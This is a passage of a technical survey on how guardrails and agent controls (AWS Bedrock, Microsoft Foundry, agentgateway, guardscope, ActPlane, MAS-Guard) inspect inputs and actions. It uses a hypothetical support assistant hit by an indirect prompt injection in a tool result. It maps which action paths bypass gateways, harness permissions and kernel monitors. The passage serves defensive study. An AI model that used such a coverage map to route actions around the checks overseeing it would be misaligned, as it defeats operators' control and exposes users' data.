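Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from many companies. A developer can attach a guardrail, a set of filters for such things as harmful content, personal data and prompt attacks, to each call to a model. This makes the guardrail much like a model gateway that the provider operates. One of the interfaces for calling models is the Converse API, and AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* listed in November 2026 which fields of a call the guardrail evaluates:

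| Content | Field | Evaluated? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results that the application returns | `toolResult` | No |
| Tool definitions that the application sends | `toolSpec` (description and input schema) | No |
| Tool-call arguments that the model generates | `toolUse` (input) | No |
| Prompts, system prompts and model responses | `text`, `guardContent` | Yes |

The exclusions apply to every filter, including the one that detects prompt attacks. In the support assistant, Bedrock therefore doesn't check the complaint when the database agent sends it to its model. The guardrail does evaluate model responses, so it checks the summary that the model then writes. When the summary reaches the orchestrator, the guardrail checks it again only if the harness passes it on as ordinary text rather than as the result of a tool call. A developer might choose between these formats for reasons unrelated to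 security.

Developers can also wrap the text they want checked in a `guardContent` block. If any message contains such a block, the guardrail skips text outside these blocks in every message. AWS says some filters, such as a list of banned words, still apply to everything. It suggests using the blocks to check only the latest message in a conversation.

The AWS page contradicts itself on system prompts. The table lists them as evaluated by the guardrail, but further down AWS states that the guardrail evaluates a system prompt only if the developer marks it. The second rule is safer to assume because it is more detailed and comes with examples. This matters for stored memory because a harness may well put notes from earlier sessions in the system prompt.

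According to the same page, when tracing is switched on, the service reports how many characters the guardrail checked and the total number of characters. In AWS's example, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters because the developer marked a request for heavy metal songs for checking and left a 33-character instruction unmarked. These figures give a rough estimate of c, the share of text that a check examines, for each request. AWS does not state whether the total includes skipped tool results.

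### AWS's three remedies

AWS has since extended this coverage in several ways. In March 2025, it let administrators make a guardrail mandatory through IAM, the system that controls permissions in AWS accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) says that an administrator names a guardrail in an IAM condition, and Bedrock rejects any Invoke or Converse call that specifies a different one.

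This addresses the case where a developer forgets the guardrail, and it is enforced outside the developer's control. But it does not change which fields the guardrail reads, so a call from the database agent can name the right guardrail and still contain a hostile tool result. The condition also compares only the guardrail's identity, so a call would still satisfy it if the developer had marked only one sentence for checking.

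For tool results, AWS recommends checks inside the application. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, an undated post that was online in August 2026, acknowledges that guardrails on model calls leave tool parameters, outside data and traffic between agents exposed. It gives sample code for Strands, AWS's framework for building agents. Three hooks send text to a separate Bedrock interface that checks whatever text it receives:

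- Before a run starts, a hook checks the latest user message.
- Before each tool call, a hook checks the parameters and can cancel the call.
- After each tool call, a hook checks the result and can replace it with a notice that the guardrail blocked it.

The last of these hooks would check the complaint before the database agent's model reads it. The code checks only parameters that are plain strings, so it would skip the email tool's recipients if the tool takes them as a list. In tool results, it checks only the text blocks. It submits these as "output", so Bedrock applies the guardrail's output policies to them. A developer who has set up prompt-attack detection for inputs would need to find out whether it also runs on tool results. None of the hooks checks tool descriptions.

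A company can fix all this, since the post offers the code as an example to build on. The option to limit a hook to named tools creates a harder problem. AWS demonstrates this option with two tools and one hook for each. If somebody later adds a third tool, neither hook covers it until a developer adds its name to a hook's list or writes another hook. Researchers found the same kind of omission in the Linux kernel. Leaving the option empty applies a hook to every tool, so one general hook plus stricter ones for risky tools would be safer.

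In June 2026, AWS added support for Bedrock Guardrails to the policy system that authorises actions in AgentCore, its platform for running agents (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The guardrails run at AgentCore's gateway, outside the agent's code. They can evaluate the inputs of every call to a tool, agent or model behind the gateway, and the outputs of every action that the policy allows.

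In the support assistant, AgentCore could check customer records if the company made the database server a gateway target. It could not check data from the email agent's local server unless the company also moved that server behind the gateway. Bedrock's rules for the Converse API give buyers a reason to ask which fields a guardrail reads when the target is a model, since the announcement does not specify them.

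### Microsoft Foundry's four intervention points

As of June 2026, Microsoft listed four intervention points at which Foundry, its platform for models and agents, can check content: user input, tool call, tool response and output. A guardrail is a set of controls, each of which specifies a risk and the points at which to check for it. A developer could therefore have Foundry check tool responses for indirect attacks, and it would then check the complaint on its way to the database agent.

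The two tool points were still in preview and applied only to agents developed in Foundry's own agent service. They did not cover models that an application calls directly, or agents that run elsewhere, even those a company had registered with Foundry.

In Foundry, an agent with no guardrail of its own inherits its model's guardrail. If the agent has one, it completely replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail detects violence in the input and output, and the agent's guardrail does the same with a different threshold. Foundry applies the agent's threshold to the user's input and the final answer. It doesn't scan the tool calls or tool responses, because the agent's guardrail has no control for them.

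By the same rule, if a developer gives an agent a new guardrail to block personal data, the agent would lose the model's detection of prompt attacks unless the new guardrail includes it too. Some controls also work only on models. One is spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model tell it apart from instructions. If a guardrail with a model-only control covers both a model and an agent, the control has no effect on the agent, even though agents are usually the ones that read tool results.

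### The Agent Control Specification

The Agent Control Specification divides the agent loop more finely. It is the policy layer of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which puts Errico's AARM specification into practice. Posta, in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a June 2026 post on the blog of the open-source gateway agentgateway, lists its eight intervention points and suggests where to enforce each one:

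| Intervention point | When it applies | Suggested place |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the run begins | Inside the agent |
| `input` | When the request arrives, before the loop starts | Inside the agent |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives the context | Gateway |
| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the harness acts | Gateway |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool call runs | Gateway |
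| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns, before the agent gets the result | Gateway |
| `output` | On the final response to the user | Inside the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | When the session ends | Inside the agent |

The point before the model call matters most for inputs. According to Posta, a check there inspects everything the harness has assembled, namely messages, context and tool definitions. All seven of the support assistant's input channels pass through this point, including memory and messages between agents, which have no separate points in the specification.

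But an intervention point is only a place where a check can run. Posta assigns this one to agentgateway's existing guardrails for model traffic, which did not inspect everything in a request. Comparing products by their number of intervention points would miss this gap.

### What agentgateway's prompt guards read, by version

Agentgateway can act as both a model gateway and a tool gateway. Its prompt guards inspect requests to models and the responses. A guard may search for fixed patterns or pass the text to an outside service, such as OpenAI's moderation service or a Bedrock guardrail. Which parts of a request the guards read has changed:

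| Version or date | Tool results in a request | Guards that can read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Only if the operator selects them | Pattern guard |
| 1.6 | No change announced | No change announced |
| Documentation of 4 December 2026 | By default | Pattern guard and four outside services |

agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.5 introduced a setting called `scope`, which selects the system prompt, messages, tool output or tool input. Tool content was opt-in, and a guard without the setting worked as it had before. Only the pattern guard supported the setting. An operator could therefore search tool results for credit card numbers or known attack phrases, but could not use the setting to send them to a classifier.

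By 4 December 2026, agentgateway's *About guardrails* described a different default, in which request guards inspect the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results, and skip only the arguments of tool calls. The setting now also works with OpenAI's moderation and with the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The new default was probably introduced in version 1.7, but the release notes do not confirm this. agentgateway's *Release notes* for 1.6, still the latest version on 27 October, list no change to the scope and refer to 1.7 as a future release. The December documentation does not specify which version introduced the default. Operators running 1.6 or earlier should therefore not rely on it, and should set the scope explicitly where their version allows.

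The change makes it possible to compare placements using the same guardrail. According to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, also from December 2026, a Bedrock guardrail that agentgateway calls on a request checks tool results by default. If the developer attaches the same guardrail to a Converse call, it doesn't check them. The complaint is therefore checked in the first arrangement but not in the second, even if the filters and thresholds are identical.

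In December, the guards still ran only on routes that carry a conversation, so embeddings, reranking and "passthrough" traffic crossed the gateway unchecked. Version 1.6 may have increased passthrough traffic. Under the gateway's simplified configuration for models, earlier versions recognised a request by the end of its path, so they treated a call to `/tenant-a/v1/messages` as a conversation. From 1.6, the gateway matches the whole path and forwards such a call as passthrough unless the operator has configured the prefix. An upgrade could therefore switch off a company's guards while its agents keep working normally. The release notes warn of the lost format conversion but do not mention guards.

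Custom checks also cover less of the input. A company can connect its own classifier to agentgateway through a webhook, a web address to which the gateway sends the text. The scope setting for a request webhook accepts only the system prompt and messages, so the company can't use that setting to send tool results to the classifier.

A mistake with the scope setting can also remove coverage, because any value replaces the default list. If an operator enters only tool-call arguments, intending to add them to the defaults, the guard stops inspecting the system prompt, the messages and the tool results. Adding Bedrock's `guardContent` blocks or Foundry's agent guardrails can also remove existing checks.

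Agentgateway has separate MCP guardrails that inspect tool arguments and results, according to its *About MCP guardrails*. Posta shows a configuration that also applies them to the tool lists that servers send. This is the clearest provision for checking tool descriptions in any of these products. The prompt guards' scope setting has no option for tool definitions, so if the company has not routed a server through the gateway, that server's tool descriptions can still reach the model unchecked.

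### Tools that the provider runs

Results from tools that the provider runs, such as Codex's web search, enter the context after the request has left a model gateway. The SDK's tool guardrails also don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools, and a tool gateway receives neither the call nor the result.

A model gateway may receive a server-side tool's result only after the model has acted on it. agentgateway treats these results as tool output when a later request sends them back to the model, but its guards do not read encrypted results.

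The provider is better placed to add a check here. Foundry's tool-response point is inside Microsoft's agent service, so it could cover tools that Microsoft runs, although Foundry's overview does not list which tools the point covers. In OpenAI's SDK, a company can replace the hosted search with a function tool and attach a tool guardrail to that function tool.

### Coverage of the seven input channels

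The table compares the products on the seven channels of the support assistant. "Read by default" means a check reads the channel once a developer sets it up without changing its scope. "Optional" means the developer must add a control, a route or a marking. The entries apply when the search step puts help articles into ordinary text before the orchestrator starts, stored notes go into the system prompt, and agents pass messages as text, using handoffs in OpenAI's SDK. If the harness delivers any of these as tool results, the rows for tool results apply.

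| Input channel | OpenAI Agents SDK | Bedrock Converse | AgentCore policy | Foundry agents | agentgateway 1.5 | agentgateway, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User message | Read by default | Read by default | Optional | Read by default | Read by default | Read by default |
| 2. Retrieved document | Read by default | Read by default | Optional | Read by default | Read by default | Read by default |
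| 3. Remote tool result | Optional | Not read | Optional | Optional | Optional | Read by default |
| 4. Local tool result | Optional | Not read | Not stated | Optional | Optional | Read by default |
| 5. Tool description | Not stated | Not read | Not stated | Not stated | Optional, for routed servers | Optional, for routed servers |
| 6. Stored memory | Not stated | Optional | Not stated | Not stated | Read by default | Read by default |
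| 7. Message from another agent | Not read | Read by default | Optional | Not stated | Read by default | Read by default |

Nearly every product checks the user's message by default, but only agentgateway, according to its newest documentation, does the same for tool results. These defaults are poorly suited to indirect injection, which arrives in tool results rather than in the user's message. With most of these products, if a company turned on guardrails and kept the default settings, nothing would check the record before the database agent's model read it.

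Vendors have reasons for not checking tool results by default. Many of these filters began as moderation for chat applications, where the risky text comes from the user or the model. Tool results are also long and frequent, so checking them adds cost and delay. Most of the products can check them, so the gap is largely a matter of default settings. Bedrock's Converse API is the exception because no setting makes its guardrail check a tool result in place, so the developer needs a second check elsewhere.

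The table can't show how common unchecked tool results are, because vendors don't publish how many customers change the defaults. A product may also inspect a field that its documentation never mentions, so "not stated" does not mean "not read". Documentation also contains mistakes. In the March 2026 copy of OpenAI's guide, the sample guardrail against maths homework has its condition reversed, so a developer who copied it would have let homework through and blocked everything else. The November guide has the correct condition.

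A company can test its own installation by putting a harmless marker phrase into each channel and looking for it in the guard's records. Agentgateway's audit mode suits this test because a guard records what it detects and lets the text through unchanged. Since version 1.6, its `guardrails` log variable has an entry for every guard that ran, including those that found nothing. An operator who logs it can tell whether a guard missed the phrase or never ran.

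## Measurements of which agent actions a control sees

Vendors can document which parts of a request their checks read, but an agent can also act without sending the check a request. For example, a company may block its email tool from sending to outside addresses while the agent can still start a mail program from a shell. *Metis* (2026) points out that an agent can produce equivalent effects through tools with different checks, so a gate on an agent's actions has to report which routes it covers.

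Toyoda and colleagues found no earlier work that had measured a control's coverage of agent actions against an independent record. Their tool, *guardscope*, runs a fixed set of actions on an agent and compares the control's log with what the operating system's kernel recorded. The results concern actions, such as calling a tool or writing a file, but several of the routes used for these actions also bring text back to the model.

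### Fifteen paths from a decision to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. They fall into six groups:

- Calls to tool servers (four paths): over HTTP, over standard input and output, over another local transport such as a Unix socket, or from inside another tool whose own code calls a server.
- Work inside the harness (two): a function that changes only the program's memory, or a built-in tool that opens a file or a network socket directly.
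- Programs that the harness starts (two): a subprocess that finishes before the tool call returns, or a background process that keeps running afterwards.
- Other network connections (two): one straight to an outside address, or one to a helper program on the same machine that may pass the request on.
- Work handed over (two): to another agent, or to a scheduler or similar service that carries it out later.
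- Channels without an ordinary tool call (three): the harness acts directly on the model's text, as the coding assistant Aider does; the client reads a document or prompt from a tool server; or a tool server sends a request back to the harness.

In the support assistant, the customer lookup is an HTTP call, the outgoing mail is a call over standard input and output, and the orchestrator's instruction to the email agent is a handover.

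If an agent runs a script and waits for it to finish, a check on the tool call at least happens before anything the script does. But the script can leave behind a process that acts an hour later, when no check is due. Work given to the system's scheduler is even harder to trace, because the program that runs it is not a descendant process of the harness.

The list's fifteen paths come from the routes that actions take in existing harnesses. The researchers discussed the list with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol, which proposed their own lists and reviewed the other lists. This is a sensible way to find omissions, but it does not prove that the list is complete.

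### Eight designs and what each one covers

Toyoda and colleagues then define eight designs, numbered T0 to T7, from the places where existing products put their controls:

- T0: no control.
- T1: a gateway in front of remote tool servers.
- T2: the same gateway, on a network that blocks all other outgoing connections.
- T3: T2, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway.
- T4: the harness's own permission settings.
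- T5: those permission settings plus a gateway for remote tool servers.
- T6: a policy engine inside the agent's process, at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls.
- T7: a control in the operating system's kernel.

An action counts as checked if its path crosses a point where the control makes decisions. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy stops it, such as the blocked network in T2. Otherwise, it counts as bypassed. Some outcomes are conditional because they depend on how a company has connected the parts. The following table condenses the matrix for the 15 paths and omits T0 because every path bypasses it.

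| Path | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4–T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Local tool call (two paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Function in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Subprocess | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
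| Direct file or socket operation, local helper, background process, request from a tool server (four paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Work given to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Conditional |
| Delegation to another agent | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Checked |
| Tool call from inside another tool, non-tool protocol operation (two paths) | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
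| Harness acts directly on model output | Bypassed | Conditional | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |

A plain gateway therefore checks one path unconditionally, or three if the local servers are routed through it. The harness's own permissions cover five paths, and a check in the kernel covers 13. No single design checks every path. Five paths bypass every design except the kernel check: direct file or socket operations, local helpers, background processes, scheduled work and requests from tool servers.

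The blocked network in T2 and T3 is useful but crude. It stops direct connections whether or not they are harmful, so it blocks routine software updates as well as leaks of customer data.

Two parts of the matrix are open to dispute. The researchers mark direct operations as bypassing harness permissions because, they say, there is no dispatch to inspect. Their examples of direct operations are the Read, Write and Edit tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But they also write that a tool call exists on this path, and their example of what harness permissions can inspect is a call that reads a file. Where a harness applies its permissions to built-in file tools, the count of five uncovered paths is probably too high.

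The results for T5, which combines a gateway with harness permissions, are also odd. The matrix marks non-tool protocol operations, and tool calls from inside other tools, as conditional for the gateway alone but as bypassed for T5, although the combination should cover everything the gateway covers alone. Toyoda and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How *guardscope* tests a control

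The matrix is a set of predictions about positions. To assess a particular product, *guardscope* starts with a static analysis of its source code. It works through a checklist of what the product would have to intercept on each path and looks for the code that intercepts it. It then rates each path as checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and cites the files that support the verdict.

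*guardscope* then tests a running system by replaying 15 prepared actions through a harness with no language model. Every run performs the same actions, so a change in the result cannot come from a model choosing differently.

Before the measurement begins, the test harness submits an action that the control's policy forbids. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log. Without this readiness test, a control that was still starting up would look like one that agents can bypass.

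Throughout the run, a separate sensor called Tracee records kernel events using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. *guardscope* checks the control's log against Tracee's record, which it treats as the ground truth. If the kernel record contains an action for which the control logged no decision, the action took effect unchecked. *guardscope* accepts a logged refusal only if the kernel record contains no trace of the action.

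An agent's own log could not serve as this independent record. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. The log contains one command, no matter how many files the script reads or hosts it contacts.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a longer gap. An agent's script wrote a file, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. The trace from Langfuse, which records what an application reports about its model calls, stopped before the second program. The paper's kernel monitor reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on each of two machines. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the results show that the method is repeatable but are little evidence of how it would handle other chains. The monitor does not yet cover memory-mapped files, for example.

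### Results for the eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for the gateway designs. The harness was Pi, whose own permissions and policy engine were used for T4 and T6. The kernel control was ActPlane, which also uses eBPF. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or opened direct network connections.

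| Design | The seven tool calls | The eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | All bypassed |
| T2 | HTTP calls checked, local calls bypassed | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| T3 | All checked | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| T4, T5 and T6 | All checked | All bypassed |
| T7 (ActPlane) | All bypassed | Seven checked, one bypassed |

T5 is the most instructive of these for a company that already has a gateway and a harness with permission settings. With both turned on, the controls examined every tool call. Eight actions still took effect without any policy decision, and the logs of the two controls would have looked complete.

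ActPlane had almost the opposite result. It checked and allowed six actions and killed one subprocess, but it missed all seven tool calls and a UDP send, a network message that needs no prior connection. Toyoda and colleagues trace the UDP miss to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks, the points in the kernel where its programs run, and also attribute the missed tool calls to hook coverage.

The paper nevertheless reports that the runs confirmed the matrix for the kernel design. This overstates the result, because the matrix predicts that a kernel control can check all four paths in the test, but ActPlane checked only seven of 15 actions. The 13 paths are better read as the most a kernel control could cover if someone wrote all the hooks.

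On these counts, harness permissions and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The blocked network in T2 stopped the remaining one, the UDP send. The researchers did not run these controls together, so the counts show only that at least one of the three checked or stopped each action in one test.

With the plain gateway, a second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi. Two processor types also gave the same counts for T0 to T3 and T5. This supports the view that the placement determined the outcome rather than the harness, although OpenClaw ran only one of the eight designs.

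The workload covers only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local calls over standard input and output, direct operations and direct network connections. The other entries in the matrix, including every conditional one, come from reasoning about designs. In the runs, actions that spawned processes bypassed the harness controls, although the matrix lists subprocesses as checked by those controls. The researchers do not count the subprocess path among the four they tested, so these actions presumably started outside the harness's dispatcher. The runs therefore did not test whether harness permissions check an ordinary subprocess.

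ActPlane's programs failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that the researchers tried. On the third, ActPlane ran in a mode that relies on tracepoints. According to its developers, tracepoints let it observe an operation and terminate the process afterwards, but refusing an operation beforehand requires a different kernel interface.

### How ActPlane works, and its own tests

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,116 statements from the instruction files that 64 popular software repositories provide for coding agents, and classed 1,361 as policies. A kernel control could enforce 607 of these, or 45 percent. Most of the others concerned the contents of files or how the agent should reason and write.

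Many of the policies were incomplete as written. Enforcing "Run the tests before committing", for example, requires knowing which command runs the tests in that project. Nearly three quarters of the policies with some observable effect depended on the project or the current task in this way. The kernel doesn't have this information, so ActPlane lets an agent, which does, write the concrete rule. The kernel then applies the rule, because the agent can't be trusted to enforce it on itself.

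A rule in ActPlane names a source, an operation and a response, which can be notifying the agent, refusing the operation or terminating the process. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints so that it can connect events that happen at different times. A process that reads a file of secrets acquires the file's label and passes it to its child processes and to any file it writes. If a process with that label later tries to connect to an outside address, a rule against that combination applies, however many programs ran between the read and the connection.

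Rules loaded before the agent starts are binding. A running agent can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents but cannot remove inherited ones, so an injection that takes over the agent cannot remove the binding rules. Rules that the agent writes for itself only help a cooperative agent.

The main test used 38 rules from 15 repositories. For each rule, a coding agent produced two runs that complied and three that broke it:

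- directly, through a tool call;
- through a script that the agent wrote first and ran later;
- through a harmless-looking file that hid the forbidden step.

This gave 76 permitted runs and 114 violations. Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with a language model that judged each tool call, pattern matching on tool calls, and FIDES, a system that tracks the flow of data between tool calls. They also tested a version of ActPlane that gave the agent a refusal without an explanation. A violation counted as corrected only if the agent complied afterwards.

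| Control | Violations corrected (of 114) | Permitted runs left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the violations, and the three controls at the tool-call level detected 34 to 40 percent. Most of the difference came from indirect violations. All the controls performed about equally well on direct violations, but the three tool-level controls detected almost none of the violations in which a file hid the forbidden step, because the call they inspected looked harmless.

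The size of the overall gap depends on the mix of cases. Two thirds of the violations in the test were indirect by design, and a set with fewer indirect violations would favour ActPlane less. The finding about hidden steps is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the mix.

ActPlane also interfered wrongly with 18 of the 76 permitted runs. The developers attribute 17 of these errors to overly broad rules. Letting an agent revise the rules after each missed violation raised detection to 94.7 percent, but the developers measured this on the same runs that had prompted the revisions, so detection would probably be lower on new cases.

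The comparison with bare refusals suggests that any control should explain its refusals. The version that refused without explanation detected 75.4 percent of violations, almost as many as the full version, but fewer than a third of those detections led the agent to comply. With an explanation such as "run the tests first", 97.7 percent did.

In a second test, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks with a harmful step built in, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. In some of the 28 failures, the rule was right but the agent reached the same effect by a route without a hook, such as an upload handled inside a service's own container. Others involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane is not designed to evaluate. ActPlane added 1.9 percent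 to the running time of a replay of agent work and at most 8.4 percent to that of a Linux kernel build.

A detection rate of 77 percent is consistent with a coverage of seven actions in 15 because the tests had different contents. ActPlane's developers tested rules about commands, files and connections, which its hooks were built for, whereas nearly half of *guardscope*'s actions were calls to tool servers.

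### Breadth against meaning

Suppose the email agent is about to send the complaints summary to an outside address. The harness has the tool's name, the recipients and the session the call came from. A gateway has the full request if the call goes through it. The in-process engine in Toyoda and colleagues' T6 has the argument values but not the tool's name or the session. In the kernel, the same event is a process writing to a pipe, mixed with the activity of every other program on the machine.

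Errico therefore recommends kernel controls only as a backstop. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same limit with an example closer to injection, in which a file write that follows from sound reasoning and one that follows from a poisoned memory entry are identical as system calls.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds detail but not coverage. Gateways and harness controls miss some of the same actions, such as those of background processes, and harness permissions already check every path that a gateway checks unconditionally. Adding a gateway gives a second view of remote tool calls, including the actual request and its headers.

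The conclusion holds for the five paths that no design below the kernel covers, but it is slightly too strong for the conditional entries in the matrix. A suitably configured gateway can check non-tool protocol operations, which harness permissions miss, and blocking the network stops direct connections.

Harness and kernel controls complement each other better, because the harness can check the one path that the kernel position misses, a function in the harness's memory. Research on attack detection provides some evidence for this. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded two kinds of evidence from 4,047 agent sessions. One was system calls, and the other was tool descriptions, prompts and transcripts. Detectors that used both kinds generally outperformed those that used one, and each kind was weak on some attacks that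 the other revealed.

The study's data also give reason for caution about relying on kernel evidence alone. On the system-call measures that mattered most, the median malicious session was similar to the median harmless one, and malicious and harmless sessions differed mainly at the extremes. The detectors judged sessions after they had ended, so the study does not establish that a control could have acted in time.

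Fixed rules can be more precise when a single forbidden system call is enough to prove an attack. The rules in *AgentSpy* detected four of five categories of attack that use malicious skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

Other systems try to restore the missing meaning. *AgentSight* (2025) intercepts the agent's traffic with its model and pairs it with the system calls that follow. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *AgentLoupe* and label files and processes with the model exchange they came from, so the link survives when a scheduler runs the work much later. They have not yet measured how often the labels are wrong. Both systems observe actions but do not block them.

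*AgentKernel* first decides what a tool may do, using a check with access to the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the state of its memory. The system then installs that decision in the kernel as a list of permitted operations before the tool starts. If this works as designed, the tool cannot get around the decision, but any mistake in the first check would carry over to the list.

### Where existing products stand

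Toyoda and colleagues also sorted several dozen products and research systems into the eight designs. Gateways were the largest group, and most fell under T1, the narrowest design with any control. ActPlane was the only system they identified as enforcing policy in the kernel, although they also list some isolation platforms at that level because these prevent actions without evaluating them.

Most of the classification comes from documentation and source code, and the researchers confirmed only a few entries by running the product. For a buyer, the most useful finding is that the same product can appear in several categories, so knowing which product a company uses isn't enough to tell which paths it has covered. LiteLLM's proxy is a T1 gateway when it handles remote servers and a T3 gateway when the operator has enabled local ones. Agentgateway appears under T1, T2 and T3.

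T0 groups gateways that handle only model traffic with harnesses that have no control at all. This is correct for actions, because such a gateway does not sit between the agent and its tools. The same grouping would be badly misleading for inputs, because a model gateway can receive nearly everything the agents' models read.

### Consequences for input checks

In *guardscope*, an action counts as "checked" if it crossed a point where a control makes decisions, whether or not the control decided correctly. The study's descriptions of what gateways and harnesses can inspect cover the outgoing call's name, arguments and headers, not the data returned. A gateway could therefore approve a request for a customer record and forward the record without inspecting it, and the action would still count as checked.

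If a coding agent runs a subprocess that downloads a web page, the harness's permission check can examine the command, but any hostile text is in the page that comes back. An input check has to run on the output after the command finishes and before the harness adds it to the context.

Three paths in the matrix deserve particular attention because they bring in text without an ordinary tool result.

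MCP servers can offer documents and prompt templates as well as tools. If the support assistant fetches its help articles as MCP resources, each article arrives over the same connection as a tool result but through a different kind of request. A gateway that evaluates only tool calls would forward the article unexamined. In the matrix, this path is marked as bypassed under harness permissions. Since July 2026, the protocol's HTTP headers must include the method name (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which helps a gateway recognise resource requests, but the gateway must still inspect the article's content.

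Tool servers can reverse the usual direction by sending requests to the harness, either to run a text through its model, which the protocol calls sampling, or to get information from the user. In the matrix, such requests bypass every design below the kernel, but the July release changes the mechanism behind this finding. A server now answers the client's call with a result marked as needing input, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. Because the server's text now travels in the response to the client's call, a tool gateway that reads responses could inspect it, if its developers have provided for this type of result. Sampling in general is being phased out but will keep working for at least twelve months, so companies will have to handle both old and new forms for some time.

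In every design below the kernel, a control's coverage of delegated actions depends on whether the second agent shares the first agent's dispatcher or inherits its settings. An email agent with its own harness may start with no checks on its inputs, even if the orchestrator's developer configured the orchestrator carefully.

Monitoring from the kernel covers the widest range of agent actions but reveals little about inputs. Toyoda and colleagues' kernel record contains file paths, endpoints and process histories but no content, so it can establish that an agent read a file but not that the file contained an instruction. Notes that a harness keeps in its own memory can enter the context without any system call. Observers such as *AgentSight* also read the model traffic, which gives them access to much the same text as a model gateway.

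An input counterpart of *guardscope* would need a different ground truth. It could extend the marker-phrase test by comparing the check's log with the complete request that reaches the model provider. Any marker in the request but not in the log would have arrived through an unchecked channel.

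## Controlled experiments on where checks are placed

A marker-phrase test can show that a text went through a check, but not whether the check would have stopped an attack. To find that out, researchers run the same attacks on the same agents with the checks in different places, and count how often the attacks succeed. They also count how many ordinary tasks the agents complete, because a check that blocked everything would stop every attack but also keep the agents from doing their work.

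Few experiments isolate the effect of a check's position by changing nothing else. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, concludes that the effect of a defence depends on where and when it acts, but finds little work on where to concentrate limited defences.

### A local layer and a system layer

The most detailed comparison is in *MAS-Guard*, whose developers at Oracle switched groups of checks on and off separately. Its local layer runs inside each agent, through hooks in the agent's framework, and contains three checks:

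- **User input:** The check looks for attempts to manipulate the agent and blocks the input if it finds one.
- **Tool results:** The check looks for text that acts as an instruction to the agent and blocks the result.
- **Tool calls:** The check tests whether a proposed call serves the user's request and asks for confirmation if it does not. It skips calls to tools marked as read-only.

All three are prompts to one small model, separate from the model that runs the agent. The local layer has no check for tool descriptions or for messages between agents.

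The system layer sits in the orchestration code that carries messages between users, agents and tools. For each role, the application's owner writes a charter that states the role's purpose, the message formats it accepts, the content and topics it must avoid, and the capabilities it may use. A control plane assigns a charter to every running agent and lists which agents may send messages to which others. When a message arrives, the control plane checks that the route is allowed, then tests the message against the sender's output rules and the receiver's input rules. Ordinary code can check routes, formats and capabilities, but checking the rules on topics requires a model's judgement.

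Both layers can allow an event, block it, pause it until the user confirms, or let it continue while sending the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, which the developers call reflection. If checks disagree, the most restrictive intervention applies. Nobody answered the confirmation requests in the experiments, so pausing an event had the same effect as blocking it.

In the support assistant, the local layer would check the hostile complaint when it reaches the database agent as a tool result, and the system layer would check the summary the database agent sends to the orchestrator. If both missed the attack, the local tool-call check would probably miss it too. It tests whether sending an email fits the task, which is true here, and is not designed to check whether the recipient is authorised. The system layer can have a rule for this, such as the one in a sample charter in *MAS-Guard*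 that forbids a notification agent to write to anyone the authorised task does not name.

### Results for each layer

The developers ran the system on six collections of test cases, with 6,615 attacks in total. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for agents using GPT-5.6-Terra. ASB stands for Agent Security Bench.

| Test | What the attacks try to do | Attacks | No checks | Local only | System only | Both |
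|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Spread from one agent to others | 1,000 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| AgentLeak | Make a team of agents reveal private data | 666 | 23.1 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
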